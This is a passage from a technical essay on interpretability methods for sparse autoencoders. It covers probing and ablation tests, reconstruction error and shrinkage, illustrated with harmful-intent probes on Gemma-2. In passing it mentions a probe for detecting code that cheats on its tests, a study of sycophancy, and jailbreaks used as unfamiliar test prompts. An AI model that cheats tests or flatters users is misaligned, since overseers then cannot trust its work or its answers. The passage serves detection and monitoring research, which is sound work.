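Their results show why scoring two representations separately and subtracting isn't enough. When they did this for ELMo, the part-of-speech information beyond what the input layer provides seemed to fall from 0.20 bits in the first contextual layer to 0.16 in the second. When they also gave the probe the input layer, it fell from 0.22 to 0.20. Much of the apparent decline was in information that the input layer already supplied.

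Hewitt and colleagues' probe receives its two inputs separately, but a probe on the raw activation x receives only their sum. Both S and R can be calculated from x, because the SAE computes its strengths from x, but a linear probe can't do that calculation. It has to apply the same weight vector to both parts, so their contributions can cancel.

Removing a feature can make a concept easier for a linear probe to detect, even though it destroys information. In the example of the single-entry activation that equals −1, 0 or 1, the concept is present at −1 and 1, and a linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. Removing the feature that fires at 1 changes these values to −1, 0 and 0. A retrained linear probe can then pick out the inputs that started at −1, which raises its AUROC to 0.75. A negative loss in a real ablation test is therefore not necessarily noise.

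Losses on different datasets aren't directly comparable, because the amount there is to lose varies. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, which requires inferring how much the true effects differ between studies. On a new kind of data, the gain in the share of variance explained from adding the model's activations to a simple baseline fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The largest gain that the data allowed also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The activations still supplied about 95% of it, so the smaller gain doesn't show that the representation was worse. An ablation loss could likewise halve between two sets of prompts because there was less to lose.

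### Four possible outcomes

We count S as sufficient if a probe on it performs close to the raw probe and clearly better than probes on matched random sets. We count removing S as harmful if a retrained probe loses clearly more performance than it does when matched random sets are removed. Together, the two tests have four possible outcomes.

| Sufficient? | Removal hurts? | Conclusion permitted | Conclusions not permitted |
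|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | S holds the concept, and the rest can't fully replace it | Only S holds the concept; the model uses S |
| Yes | No | S holds the concept, and so does the rest | Removing S removes the concept; S is irrelevant to it |
| No | Yes | S holds part of the concept, or helps a probe read it from the rest | S by itself encodes the concept; S is irrelevant to it |
| No | No | This kind of probe gets little from S that the rest doesn't supply | S holds nothing about the concept; the activation lacks the concept |

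People are most likely to over-interpret the results when both tests succeed. Suppose the raw probe has an AUROC of 0.99, a probe on S alone has 0.97, and a probe retrained on the activation without S has 0.93. Both tests succeed, yet most of the concept is still readable outside S. To support the claim that only S holds the concept, the retrained probe would have to score close to chance, not just well below the raw probe.

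Besides suppressors and exclusive-or, the result in the third row can occur when S and R each detect a different part of the concept, which may be the most common cause for SAE features. Suppose half of all prompts are harmful, and half of the harmful ones are about weapons. S fires only on the harmful prompts about weapons, and a feature in R fires only on the other harmful prompts. A probe on S alone is right 75% of the time, as is a probe on R alone, but a probe on both is always right. Absorption can split a concept this way, as when a feature for "short" took over part of "starts with S".

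S and R detect different prompts, but only the 100% score for both together shows this. The two 75% scores could also come from redundant features, which hold the same information. S alone gives 0.31 bits, and removing it loses 0.69. The loss is larger because confirming that a prompt is harmless takes both features. Breaking the scores down by kind of prompt would distinguish this case from a suppressor, which is at chance on every kind.

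### The same pair of scores for text explanations

Researchers who study explanations of text classifiers use a similar pair of tests on words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built a benchmark for rationales, which are the snippets of a text that supposedly account for a classifier's output. If p is the probability that the classifier gives to the class it originally chose, then

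comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

Comprehensiveness corresponds to the ablation loss, and higher values are better. Sufficiency here is a shortfall, so lower values are better, whereas a probe's score on S is better when it is higher.

The two scores can disagree on the same classifier. For movie reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared rationales based on the classifier's attention weights with rationales from LIME, which estimates each word's importance by perturbing the text. They averaged each score over rationales of between 1% and 50% of the words. Sufficiency was almost the same, 0.097 for attention and 0.093 for LIME, but comprehensiveness was 0.129 for attention and 0.187 for LIME. Random words scored 0.330 on sufficiency and 0.058 on comprehensiveness. Reviewers often repeat their verdict, so a few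 words can be enough to reproduce the classification, but removing them can leave others that support it. Human annotations can also be sufficient but incomplete. Some of the original datasets marked only enough evidence to justify the label, so DeYoung and colleagues had to collect new annotations that marked all of it.

These scores resemble a frozen probe's more than a retrained one's, because the same classifier reads the full text, the rationale and the remainder. A drop can therefore mean that the classifier handles text with pieces missing badly. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploits this by detecting the kind of input and changing the classifier's output to match. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen rationales rose from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 on full texts stayed at 58.2. Retraining on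 the reduced inputs prevents this, but the results then describe the information in the text instead of the original classifier.

### Whether only necessity shows reliance

One objection to the sufficiency test is that it doesn't measure what a system relies on, so only the ablation test counts. A probe can decode information that no later computation uses, and if removing S causes no loss, it seems odd to say that anything depended on it.

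Sufficiency alone doesn't show that a model uses a feature. Necessity is a poor criterion for use too because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, a model with a second pathway can use a feature without needing it. Necessity also doesn't show that a feature carries the concept. In the noise example, f_2 is necessary for perfect accuracy but holds no information about C.

There is good evidence that networks store information more than once, and how much this matters depends on how often they do. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) found that many random subsets of an image model's neurons, if large enough, do about as well as the whole layer on a variety of tasks. In one model, a random 10% of the neurons gave a representation over 90% similar to the full layer's. In such a layer, removing any small group of neurons would barely lower a retrained probe's accuracy,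 whatever information the group carried. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for concepts in groups of raw activation entries, likewise had to remove several groups to erase a concept as cleanly as with a trained SAE.

Experiments on language models' outputs show a similar pattern, but redundancy isn't always the best explanation. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three supposed modes of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, in a Gemma-2 model. Adding a few directions to a neutral run reproduced 86%, 98% and 40% of the behavioural shift for the three modes. Removing the same directions from a sycophantic run had less than 7% of the effect of zeroing the whole layer. Jain and colleagues attribute the contrast to redundant representation. However, zeroing a layer is so destructive that even an important contribution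 could look small beside it. Also, at one layer, a probe on what lay outside the directions recalled only 29% to 41% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing among the three modes and a neutral condition, so if there were other copies, the probe could barely detect them.

A coarse outcome measure can also hide a small effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) removed fifteen SAE features that help GPT-2 choose between two names in a sentence, and the model still chose correctly on 98% of prompts. Removing a single feature had lowered the right name's lead by 0.67 on the prompts where that feature mattered, but the average lead was 3.71. Accuracy may have stayed high largely because the lead could shrink without changing the model's choice, and not because the model had a second copy of the information.

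A researcher can test for redundancy by removing S and another set T, first separately and then together. If they hold the same information, removing both should lose more than the sum of the two separate losses. With two copies of the same bit, for example, removing either one loses nothing, but removing both loses 1 bit. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports this pattern in a small language model. Removing a single unit that distinguishes function words such as "the" from content words changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but removing units in blocks had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The paper recommends removing the feature's direction from all units at once.

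With an SAE, the researcher can look for T by removing S, retraining the probe and checking which features it relies on. This won't find a copy of the concept in the SAE's error term, which isn't split into features. When the effect of ablation is measured on the model's output, a small drop in performance may also be due to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the removal, so the same check needs a probe at the layer where S was removed.

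## Raw activations or reconstructions: how the choice changes each test

The error term e may contain a second copy of the concept, which no feature label identifies. Many experiments would miss this copy because they start from the reconstruction x̂ = x − e instead of the raw activation x. Starting from x̂ is convenient because it consists entirely of features and the constant b, so a researcher can switch off S and decode again. But leaving out e can make S look far more important than it is.

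### Three comparisons in an ablation test

Subtracting the set's contribution leaves something different in each case:

x − x_S = b + x_R + e

x̂ − x_S = b + x_R

The first is error-preserving ablation, which removes the feature set and keeps the error term in place. The two results differ by exactly e. Researchers compare activations before and after removal in three ways:

1. x with x − x_S. Both contain e, so the only difference is S, and a copy of the concept in e can keep a retrained probe's score up.
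2. x̂ with x̂ − x_S. Neither contains e, so again the only difference is S. But a copy in e can't help the probe, and the loss may look total.
3. x with x̂ − x_S. S and e both disappear, and the features get the blame for the loss of both. Even an empty S would usually show a loss, because x̂ − x_S would then be x̂ itself.

Comparing two reconstructions is a clean experiment, but it measures only what S adds to the other features. In the information identity, the loss from removing S was I(C;S|R), where R included both the other features and the error term e. Reconstructions omit e, so R contains only the other features.

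Removing S lowers a frozen linear probe's score by exactly w·x_S in both of the first two comparisons, but the probe's decisions can still differ. Suppose the probe predicts harm when the score is above 0, and on a harmful prompt S contributes 1, the error term e contributes 4 and everything else contributes −0.5. Removing S from the raw activation lowers the score from 4.5 to 3.5, so the probe still predicts harm. Removing it from the reconstruction lowers the score from 0.5 to −0.5, so the probe no longer does. Tiwari and colleagues saw this happen with a published probe for detecting code that cheats on its tests. Most of that probe's score came from the error term.

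### A concept in two directions

Let C be 1 or −1 with equal odds, and let the activation encode it along two perpendicular directions of length 1, u and v:

x = (C + N₁)u + (C + ½N₂)v

N₁ and N₂ are independent standard normal noise. The SAE has learned only u. Its strengths can't be negative, so it needs two features, one with direction u for when C + N₁ is positive and one with direction −u for when it is negative. (*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) questions whether opposite signs need separate features, but they do when strengths can't be negative.) S consists of these two features, which reproduce the first term exactly. For simplicity, b is zero and there are no other features, so x̂ = x_S = (C + N₁)u and e = (C + ½N₂)v.

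Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The best guess from u alone is the sign of C + N₁, which is right with probability Φ(1), or 84.1%. The noise along v is half as large, so the accuracy from v alone is Φ(2), or 97.7%. The best probe on both weights each direction by its signal divided by its noise variance, which gives w = u + 4v. When C is 1, the probe's score has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of √(1 + 16 × 0.25) = √5, so the probe is right with probability Φ(√5), or 98.7%.

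| What the probe receives | Vector | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | x | 98.7% |
| Reconstruction | x̂ | 84.1% |
| S alone | x_S | 84.1% |
| Error term alone | e | 97.7% |
| Raw minus S | x − x_S | 97.7% |
| Reconstruction minus S | x̂ − x_S | 50% |

Measured against raw activations, S is neither sufficient nor indispensable. S alone scores 14.6 points below the raw probe, and removing it lowers accuracy by only 1.0 point. Someone who worked only with reconstructions would conclude the opposite, because there S does as well as the whole reconstruction and accuracy falls to chance without it.

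Comparing x with x̂ − x_S would show a drop of 48.7 points, from 98.7% to 50%. How much of this is due to S depends on whether S or e is removed first. If e is removed first, that accounts for 14.6 points and removing S accounts for the other 34.1. If S is removed first, that accounts for 1.0 point and removing e accounts for the other 47.7. S and e largely duplicate each other, so most of the drop appears when the second of them is removed.

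The example also shows why an ablation means little unless S is complete. If S contained only the feature for positive values, removing it from the reconstruction would leave the accuracy at 84.1%. The feature for negative values is on exactly when C + N₁ is below zero, so a probe could still recover the sign from it.

### Why recent papers keep the error term

Several papers from 2026 make error-preserving edits, mostly to see how a feature affects a model's output. Most of these edits follow one formula. To multiply the strengths in S by a factor α, they compute

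x′ = x + (α − 1)x_S

Setting α to 0 removes S, and values above 1 amplify it. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) edit the features of image models and turn the result back into a picture to show what a feature represents. They describe decoding the edited strengths directly as naive, because the SAE's errors can affect every dimension and mix with the intended change. Baker gives the same reason for subtracting only what the selected features contribute.

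Gu and colleagues also note that the formula returns the original activation when α is 1. Decoding the unedited strengths gives x̂ instead. A researcher who uses decoded edits can therefore run a decoded edit that changes nothing, to measure how much damage the reconstruction does on its own. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend such null edits as a control.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It inserts full reconstructions only to check the quality of the SAE. Its edits keep the reconstruction error e, since the aim is to steer the robot's behaviour rather than overwrite it completely. Guo and colleagues need to keep e because their formula for the gap between a probe's prediction and the first-order effect of an edit applies to edits that keep it. A decoded edit would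 change the activation by −x_S − e, so every result would include the effect of losing e.

Other researchers leave e out on purpose. In its main measurements, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* compares the model's output on a reconstruction with its output on the same reconstruction minus one feature. The stated reason is that comparing the edited reconstruction with the raw activation would mix in the reconstruction error. That is a good reason not to change S and e together, but comparing the raw activation with and without the feature would also avoid the problem. Results from reconstructions describe a model running on x̂, which may behave differently from the original model.

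In its two tests based on SHIFT, *SAEBench* adds e back after editing the features, because omitting a potentially large error could destabilize the model and cause unintended effects. It leaves e out of a third test, RAVEL, which copies feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. Keeping e often lowered the RAVEL score by about 0.02, compared with a top score of 0.87 for a supervised method. This is probably because the retained error comes from "Paris" and holds some information about France. If so, dropping e helps the edit succeed but hides that the features don't hold everything the model knows about the city's country.

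Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that keeping the reconstruction error e in an edit isolates the change but does not guarantee that the edited activation resembles anything the model normally produces. This matters most when the experiment measures behaviour, because the model's later layers can't adapt to unusual activations as a probe retrained at the same layer can.

### In a sufficiency test, the error term stays out

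A researcher used to error-preserving edits might run a sufficiency test by subtracting every feature outside S from the raw activation, which leaves b + x_S + e. In the example this is x itself, and the probe scores 98.7%. Passing this test isn't evidence that S is sufficient, because an empty set would score 97.7%, the accuracy of the error term alone.

The rules for both tests follow from treating the reconstruction error e as part of the rest of the activation, outside S. A sufficiency test must remove e because it measures what S can do without the rest. An ablation test measures what the rest can do once S is removed, so it must keep e.

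Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, follow both rules. They test whole dictionaries on GPT-2 Small, a small language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". To test sufficiency, they replace activations with reconstructions, which drops the error term e. To test necessity, they replace each reconstruction with its average and keep e. They then compare the damage with that from averaging the entire activation. If e could support the task by itself, the damage would be small even when the reconstructions were fully sufficient.

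This test needs no labels or interpretations, but it judges only the dictionary as a whole. To judge a set within the dictionary, a researcher can use the reconstruction as an intermediate step. With each name standing for the score of a probe trained on that vector,

raw − S = (raw − reconstruction) + (reconstruction − S)

The first difference measures the information the SAE lost, and the second measures the information it kept in features outside S. In the example these are 14.6 points and 0, so choosing better features from the same dictionary wouldn't help. Absorption shows the opposite pattern, because the missing information is still in the reconstruction. A linear probe on the reconstruction would also have helped explain why the chess features of Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the board less well than probes on raw activations.

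If the sufficiency test uses the strengths f_S rather than the summed vector x_S, the intermediate step in the split should be the full list of strengths, because a linear probe can sometimes extract more information from the strengths than from x̂. The first difference can also be negative. For example, a probe trained on few prompts may overfit noise in the raw activations and do better on a reconstruction that has dropped that noise.

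### Two accounts without retraining

A researcher can also measure how much of the concept is in e without training any new probes. One way starts from a frozen probe, whose score splits up as before, now with a separate term for each feature:

w·x + c = (c + w·b) + Σ f_i (w·d_i) + w·e

The sum runs over all features, and the last term is the probe's score on x minus its score on x̂. Subtracting each term's average on harmless prompts from its average on harmful prompts removes the constant and divides the gap in scores among the features and the error term. In the example, the average score is 5 when C is 1 and −5 when C is −1. S accounts for 2 of this gap of 10, and e accounts for 8.

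Some attributions omit the reconstruction error e. Tiwari and colleagues write the probe's output as approximately the sum over features, then rank the features by w·d_i. This approximation is safe for explaining differences between prompts only if w·e is small or varies little across them, and checking this takes one subtraction per prompt.

*SAEBench* uses a similar calculation to detect absorption. For each word, it adds up the contributions of a letter's main features along the probe's direction and compares the total with the raw activation's component in that direction. The word counts as a case of absorption if the total is smaller and other features aligned with the probe contribute at least a set share of the raw component. It doesn't count if the missing part is in the error term instead.

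The result depends on which probe the researcher uses. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic regressions with different penalties on large weights. All of them classified at least 98% of the training examples correctly, but they relied on different features. The team compared each penalized probe's top 30 features with the unpenalized probe's top 30. The number of features on both lists, divided by the number on at least one, was 0.62 for a weak penalty, 0.43 for a stronger one and 0.07 for the strongest. They therefore based their main analysis on a truth direction that is defined without a penalty setting.

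A share of the score also differs from a share of the accuracy. In the example, S supplies only a fifth of the gap, but a probe on S alone is right 84.1% of the time. A suppressor can supply none of the gap and still be necessary for perfect accuracy.

The second account needs no probe. The difference between the class means, δ, splits into the differences for the three parts:

δ = δ_S + δ_R + δ_e

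The theorem in *LEACE* implies that a linear probe can detect the concept in x̂ − x_S exactly when δ_R is nonzero, and in x − x_S exactly when δ_R + δ_e is nonzero. In the example, δ_R is zero but δ_e is not, so the probe scores at chance when x_S is subtracted from the reconstruction x̂ and 97.7% when it is subtracted from the raw activation x.

The class means show where the concept is, but not how reliably a probe can read it. In the example, δ_S is 2u and δ_e is 2v, which have the same length even though e gives far better accuracy, because averaging removes the noise that limits the probe. Sampling error also means that δ_e will never be exactly zero in a finite sample. With 100 prompts of each kind, its expected squared length is 2% of the error term's total variance even if the true means are equal. Recomputing δ_e with shuffled labels shows whether the observed length is larger than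 chance would produce.

### Frozen probes and shrunken reconstructions

A frozen probe can fail on a reconstruction even when the SAE has preserved all the information the probe uses. The usual cause is shrinkage, in which the original sparsity penalty lowers the feature strengths and so tends to make the whole reconstruction too small.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this in an artificial model that represented 32 known features in 8 dimensions. After training SAEs on the model's activations, Bal kept the same features active and refitted only their strengths. For an SAE trained with the usual penalty, the refitted strengths were 22.5% higher, and refitting closed 91.2% of its reconstruction gap. For a TopK SAE, which has no such penalty, the strengths changed by only −0.05%.

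Suppose b is zero and the reconstruction x̂ is 0.75x. On raw activations, w·x is 10 for every harmful prompt and 6 for every harmless one, and the probe's constant c is −8. The scores are 2 and −2, so the probe labels every prompt correctly. On the reconstructions, w·x̂ is 7.5 and 4.5, and the scores are −0.5 and −3.5. The probe now labels every prompt harmless, which gives 50% accuracy on a balanced dataset.

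The reconstructions still carry the concept despite the 50% accuracy, since the frozen probe's AUROC remains 1 and a retrained probe would be perfect. Ablating S from these reconstructions could also make S look irrelevant when it isn't, because accuracy stays at 50% even if the scores fall further.

The threshold can also be off without any shrinkage if the error term has a nonzero average along w. Adding back the average of what was dropped, as in the sufficiency test, works in both cases. In the shrinkage example, this raises both scores by 2 and makes every label correct again, although the gap between the classes is still 3 instead of 4.

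A standard check for shrinkage is the relative reconstruction bias, which *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) derives as

γ = (average of ‖x̂‖²) / (average of x̂·x)

Dividing the reconstruction by γ gives it the scale that best matches the raw activation. A value of 1 means no overall bias, and lower values mean shrinkage. Here γ is 0.75. In the example with two directions, γ is exactly 1 because the error term is perpendicular to the reconstruction, yet the SAE misses the better copy of the concept. A γ of 1 therefore rules out a uniform change of scale but is little help in identifying what the reconstruction is missing.

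Shrinkage is also a problem for error-preserving ablation. If x̂ is 0.75x, then e is 0.25x, a scaled-down copy of the entire activation. Suppose S accounts for everything in the reconstruction related to harmful intent. Subtracting x_S removes three quarters of that signal and leaves a quarter in e, which a retrained probe can detect just as well by using larger weights. The concept is still in the activation, but it survived because the SAE set the strengths of the features in S too low, not because the model has a separate copy elsewhere.

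Refitting the strengths in S before subtracting them should remove most of this residue. Alternatively, a researcher can take x − x_S, project out all the directions in S, and retrain the probe. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the surviving signal was mostly a residue of S. In the example with two directions, accuracy would stay at 97.7%, because e is perpendicular to both features. The projection also removes anything that other features contribute along those directions, so the researcher needs to compare the drop with the drop that the same procedure produces on matched random sets.

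### The arms of a full test

A full test trains a separate probe on each of these, using the same training prompts and the same held-out prompts:

1. the raw activation, x
2. the reconstruction, x̂
3. S alone, as x_S or f_S
4. the error term alone, e
5. the raw activation minus S, x − x_S
6. the reconstruction minus S, x̂ − x_S
7. matched random sets in place of S, for each arm that involves S

The raw activation, S alone and the raw activation minus S are enough to run the two tests, as long as each has its random controls. The remaining arms help explain the results and take little extra compute, because every arm uses stored activations and needs no further runs of the language model.

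| Pattern | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| The reconstruction scores well below the raw activation | The SAE lost part of what a linear probe can read, and choosing other features won't restore it |
| The reconstruction is close to the raw activation, but S is well below both | The missing part is in features outside S |
| Raw minus S scores high, reconstruction minus S scores low | What survives is in the error term, as a separate copy or as a residue of S |
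| Raw minus S and reconstruction minus S both score high | Features outside S hold the concept too, and the error term may as well |
| S alone scores high, and both versions without S score near chance | S holds nearly everything that this kind of probe can read |

Only the last pattern supports the claim that S alone holds the concept, and only at this layer and for this kind of probe. The two-direction example shows both the first and third patterns. Without raw activations, an experimenter would have put it in the last row.

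Sometimes a probe on the error term e scores high while a probe on the raw activation minus S scores near chance. This can happen because x − x_S is the sum b + x_R + e, and x_R can cancel the signal in e. Suppose a feature outside S fires by mistake on harmless prompts. It adds its direction to x_R, so e must contain the opposite amount for the total to equal the raw activation. A probe on e alone can use that correction to identify the harmless prompts, but in x − x_S the mistake and the correction cancel. The probe on e has therefore detected an error made by the SAE, rather than a copy of the concept that remains in the model's activation after S is removed.

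## What the reconstruction error has been found to contain

The error term e is a deterministic function of the activation x, because the same activation always gives the same reconstruction. It could contain concepts that the dictionary lacks, mistakes in the feature strengths, or a scaled-down copy of the activation left by shrinkage. To find out which, researchers have compared probes on raw activations with probes on reconstructions, trained probes on e itself, and measured how well x predicts e.

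### Harmful intent on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

The harmful-intent study by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that an SAE can lose part of a concept. They probed layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9b, training on 4,046 prompts and testing on 1,014 similar ones and 3,850 unfamiliar ones, which came from other datasets and used other tricks. The training prompts included harmless requests to count the words in a dangerous text, while the unfamiliar set had requests to repeat the text in capitals or find synonyms for its key words. Two jailbreaks also appeared only in the unfamiliar set.

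The probe on raw activations was nearly perfect on all three sets. Probes trained on reconstructions scored lower, by the amounts shown in the table.

| SAE | Training prompts | Similar test prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

For the original SAE, the loss was about 27 times larger on unfamiliar prompts than on similar ones. If the figures are differences in AUROC, the measure the team reports for the raw probe, using the reconstruction put one more pair of prompts in every 556 in the wrong order on the similar test set, and one more in every 21 on the unfamiliar set. Anyone who checked only the similar prompts would have concluded that the SAE had kept practically everything.

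For example, suppose an activation has two entries, and in the training data both are 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. The first entry tracks harmful intent and stays correct on new prompts. The second tracks a cue, such as punctuation, and is 1 or −1 at random on new prompts. If the SAE reconstructs only the cue, a probe on the reconstruction classifies prompts like the training data perfectly but has an AUROC of 0.5 on new ones. A probe on the raw activation that gives both entries equal weight is also perfect on prompts like the training data, but has an AUROC of 0.875 on new ones. The two probes therefore differ only on new prompts, even though the SAE lost harmful intent completely.

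The real data did contain cues like this at first. Besides the question marks, the SAE's features revealed other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and the team removed these before the main experiments. Smith and colleagues point out that removing them also helped the raw probe, which would presumably have learned the same cues. The SAE therefore helped find faults in the data, even though its reconstructions made worse detectors.

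Smith and colleagues reasonably take the loss as a sign that the SAE discards relevant information. However, the probe on reconstructions was trained on familiar prompts, and its weights may have transferred badly to unfamiliar ones. Training a new probe on reconstructions of some of the unfamiliar prompts would help distinguish these explanations. If it scored close to 1 on the rest, the reconstructions would still contain the information.

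Probes on small feature sets also generalised distinctly worse to unfamiliar prompts than the raw probe did. Single features could not match the raw probe even on the training data. Probes with five or more features came close to it on familiar prompts, and about 20 features were enough to fit the training set. The team had expected small sets to generalise better, because a probe with only a few features has less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap for these small sets. For full reconstructions, it reduced the loss on unfamiliar prompts by only about a fifth, and the team warns that its setup may be very noisy.

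Besides a poor SAE or a concept too complex for a few features, another possible explanation the team suggests is that the features may represent accidental patterns just as well as the real signal. The concept's complexity cannot explain the loss on full reconstructions, because a probe on x̂ can use every active feature at once. Apart from noise in training the probes, that loss must come from leaving out the reconstruction error e.

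### Probes trained on the error term

A more direct test is to look for concepts in e. In *What is the functional role of SAE errors* (Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Tim Hua trained linear probes on raw activations, reconstructions and error terms. The inputs were statements such as "Bob: The city of Baku is in Ukraine". Hua probed for three basic properties, including whether Alice was the speaker and whether the statement was true, and for the exclusive-or of each pair.

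Linear probes on the reconstruction error, e, initially did better than probes on the reconstruction for the exclusive-ors, and better than probes on either the reconstruction or the raw activation, x, for the basic properties. They also did consistently better on datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues' collection. These results were suspicious but possible, since e is a nonlinear function of x and could in principle make a concept easier for a linear probe to read.

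The more likely cause was the way Hua had trained the probes. He had used the AdamW optimiser, mostly with its default settings. The size of AdamW's weight updates depends little on the scale of the inputs, so settings that suit short vectors can work badly for long ones. The error terms were about half as long as the raw activations. When Hua switched to logistic regression, accuracy rose for every kind of input and the raw activations gave the best results. He now distrusts probing results from AdamW in general. It makes sense to rescale x, x̂ and e to the same average length before comparing them, and to tune each probe separately.

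A linear probe can't compute an exclusive-or from two separate features, so if it succeeds in predicting one, the activation must already contain some linear trace of the combination. Hua hypothesized that many such combinations have their own faint directions in a model's activations. An SAE gains little from reconstructing a faint direction that is seldom active, so these directions would end up in e. Theoretical work by Hänni and others makes this plausible by showing that even a layer with random weights can compute whether two arbitrary features are both present and store the answer in a nearly separate direction.

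Sam Marks offered a simpler explanation, that the combinations don't mean anything and so the SAE has no features for them. On this view, e would contain things that a probe can decode but nobody would call concepts. This is possible, because a probe could read coordinates from Kutluozen and colleagues' random network, which had never learned them.

Hua's results don't show which of the two explanations is right. Probes on the reconstruction were also very accurate on the exclusive-ors, so the SAE had lost little information about them. The comparison also relied on AdamW, which was probably why e had seemed to do better on the basic properties.

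Hua also used the truth directions from the AdamW probes to push the model towards or away from answering "True" after a statement. The direction found in e worked less well than the others. In a final experiment, he removed active features that were unrelated to the concept, in case they acted as noise for the probe. This did not beat raw activations either.

### How much of the error a linear map can predict

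Probing looks for one concept at a time. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the error term as a whole by measuring how well a linear function of x predicts it. If an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular features and the dictionary lacks some of them, the missing features' contributions end up in e, and a linear map can recover them from x. In the example with two directions, a linear map would predict e perfectly because e is the component of x along v. Mistakes in the feature strengths are harder to predict linearly because the encoder is nonlinear.

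They fitted the map on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others, using SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in e, depending on the SAE, which they summarise as about half. The squared length of e was more predictable, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained in most layers.

Shrinkage could produce the same result without any missing features, because it leaves a scaled-down copy of x in e, which a linear map can easily predict. The predicted error would then point in the same direction as x. Engels and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.5 between the two, so shrinkage explains at most some of the predictable error.

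They then examined how the error changes as the dictionary grows. The explained variance of an SAE is the share of the activations' variance that its reconstruction captures. For SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9b with about 60 active features, the published version, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), fits the unexplained share with the curve

0.186 + 2.708 · W^(−0.317)

where W is the number of features. Adding the linear prediction of e to the reconstruction lowers the unexplained share to about 0.122, whatever the size of the dictionary.

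With 16,384 features, the curve gives an unexplained share of about 31%. About 12.5 percentage points would disappear with an infinitely large dictionary, another 6.4 are linearly predictable but would remain, and 12.2 are not linearly predictable. With a million features, the first part falls to about 3 points while the other two stay the same. This split depends on the trend continuing beyond the largest SAEs tested.

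Engels and colleagues interpret the part of the error that shrinks as features the SAE hasn't learned yet. *Resurrecting the Salmon* supports this interpretation with SAEs for Gemma 2 trained only on medical text (195,000 clinical questions and answers), which reconstructed activations better than SAEs trained on broad data. A dictionary of fixed size that must cover every kind of text has to leave out many specialised features.

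The nonlinear part is harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues argue that it probably does not consist of missing features. If so, it would contain errors introduced by the SAE, or structure that a sum of fixed directions can't capture. To test this, they took the error from one SAE and trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on the linear part explained 46% of the variance, and the one trained on the nonlinear part explained 41%. The features from the linear part were also about 5 percentage points more interpretable. These differences match the researchers' prediction but are too small to show that the two parts are different in kind.

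Engels and colleagues kept the learned directions but replaced the encoder with a slower search that chose the strengths for each activation. This reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear part hardly changed. When they added either the nonlinear part or the rest of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the part added.

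None of this shows where a particular concept is. A concept can occupy very little variance, so half of the variance in e doesn't necessarily contain half of its concepts. Probing the linear part wouldn't identify missing features either. That part is a linear transformation of x, and if the transformation is invertible, a probe with no penalty on large weights can undo it and do exactly as well as a probe on x. It would then detect harmful intent in the linear part even if the SAE had reconstructed harmful intent almost perfectly.

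### Whether reconstruction errors are unusually harmful

An early result suggested that SAE errors do more damage than their size would explain. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee (2024) replaced activations in GPT-2 with their SAE reconstructions and, for comparison, with random points equally far from the original activations. Gurnee measured how much each replacement changed the model's next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For SAEs on the model's main activations, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much divergence as the random points.

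Rescaling the original activation to the length of the reconstruction changed almost nothing, so shrinkage did not cause the extra divergence. Errors building up over many tokens did not cause it either. When Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token, the reconstruction still caused more than twice as much divergence at that token as a random point did. Many reconstructions caused about as much divergence as a random point, but others caused far more.

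Gurnee suspected that the random points might be a poor comparison. If activations have 1,000 dimensions but the model uses only 500 of them, then on average half of a random error's squared length falls in unused dimensions. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so the random error would raise it about half as much as an equally long error confined to the 500 used dimensions. This alone would produce a ratio of 2.

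Later tests supported this suspicion. According to Engels and colleagues, two follow-up studies, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, moved each activation in the direction of the difference between two randomly chosen activations. With this baseline, the effect disappeared. The reconstruction errors had seemed unusually harmful because they lay in directions that the model uses, and the model doesn't use most directions. The errors can still disturb the model's predictions, but they are no longer good evidence of a special defect in SAEs. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin cites pathological errors to support the proposal that networks encode how features combine as well as the features themselves, but that proposal would need other support.

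### When one direction dominates the variance

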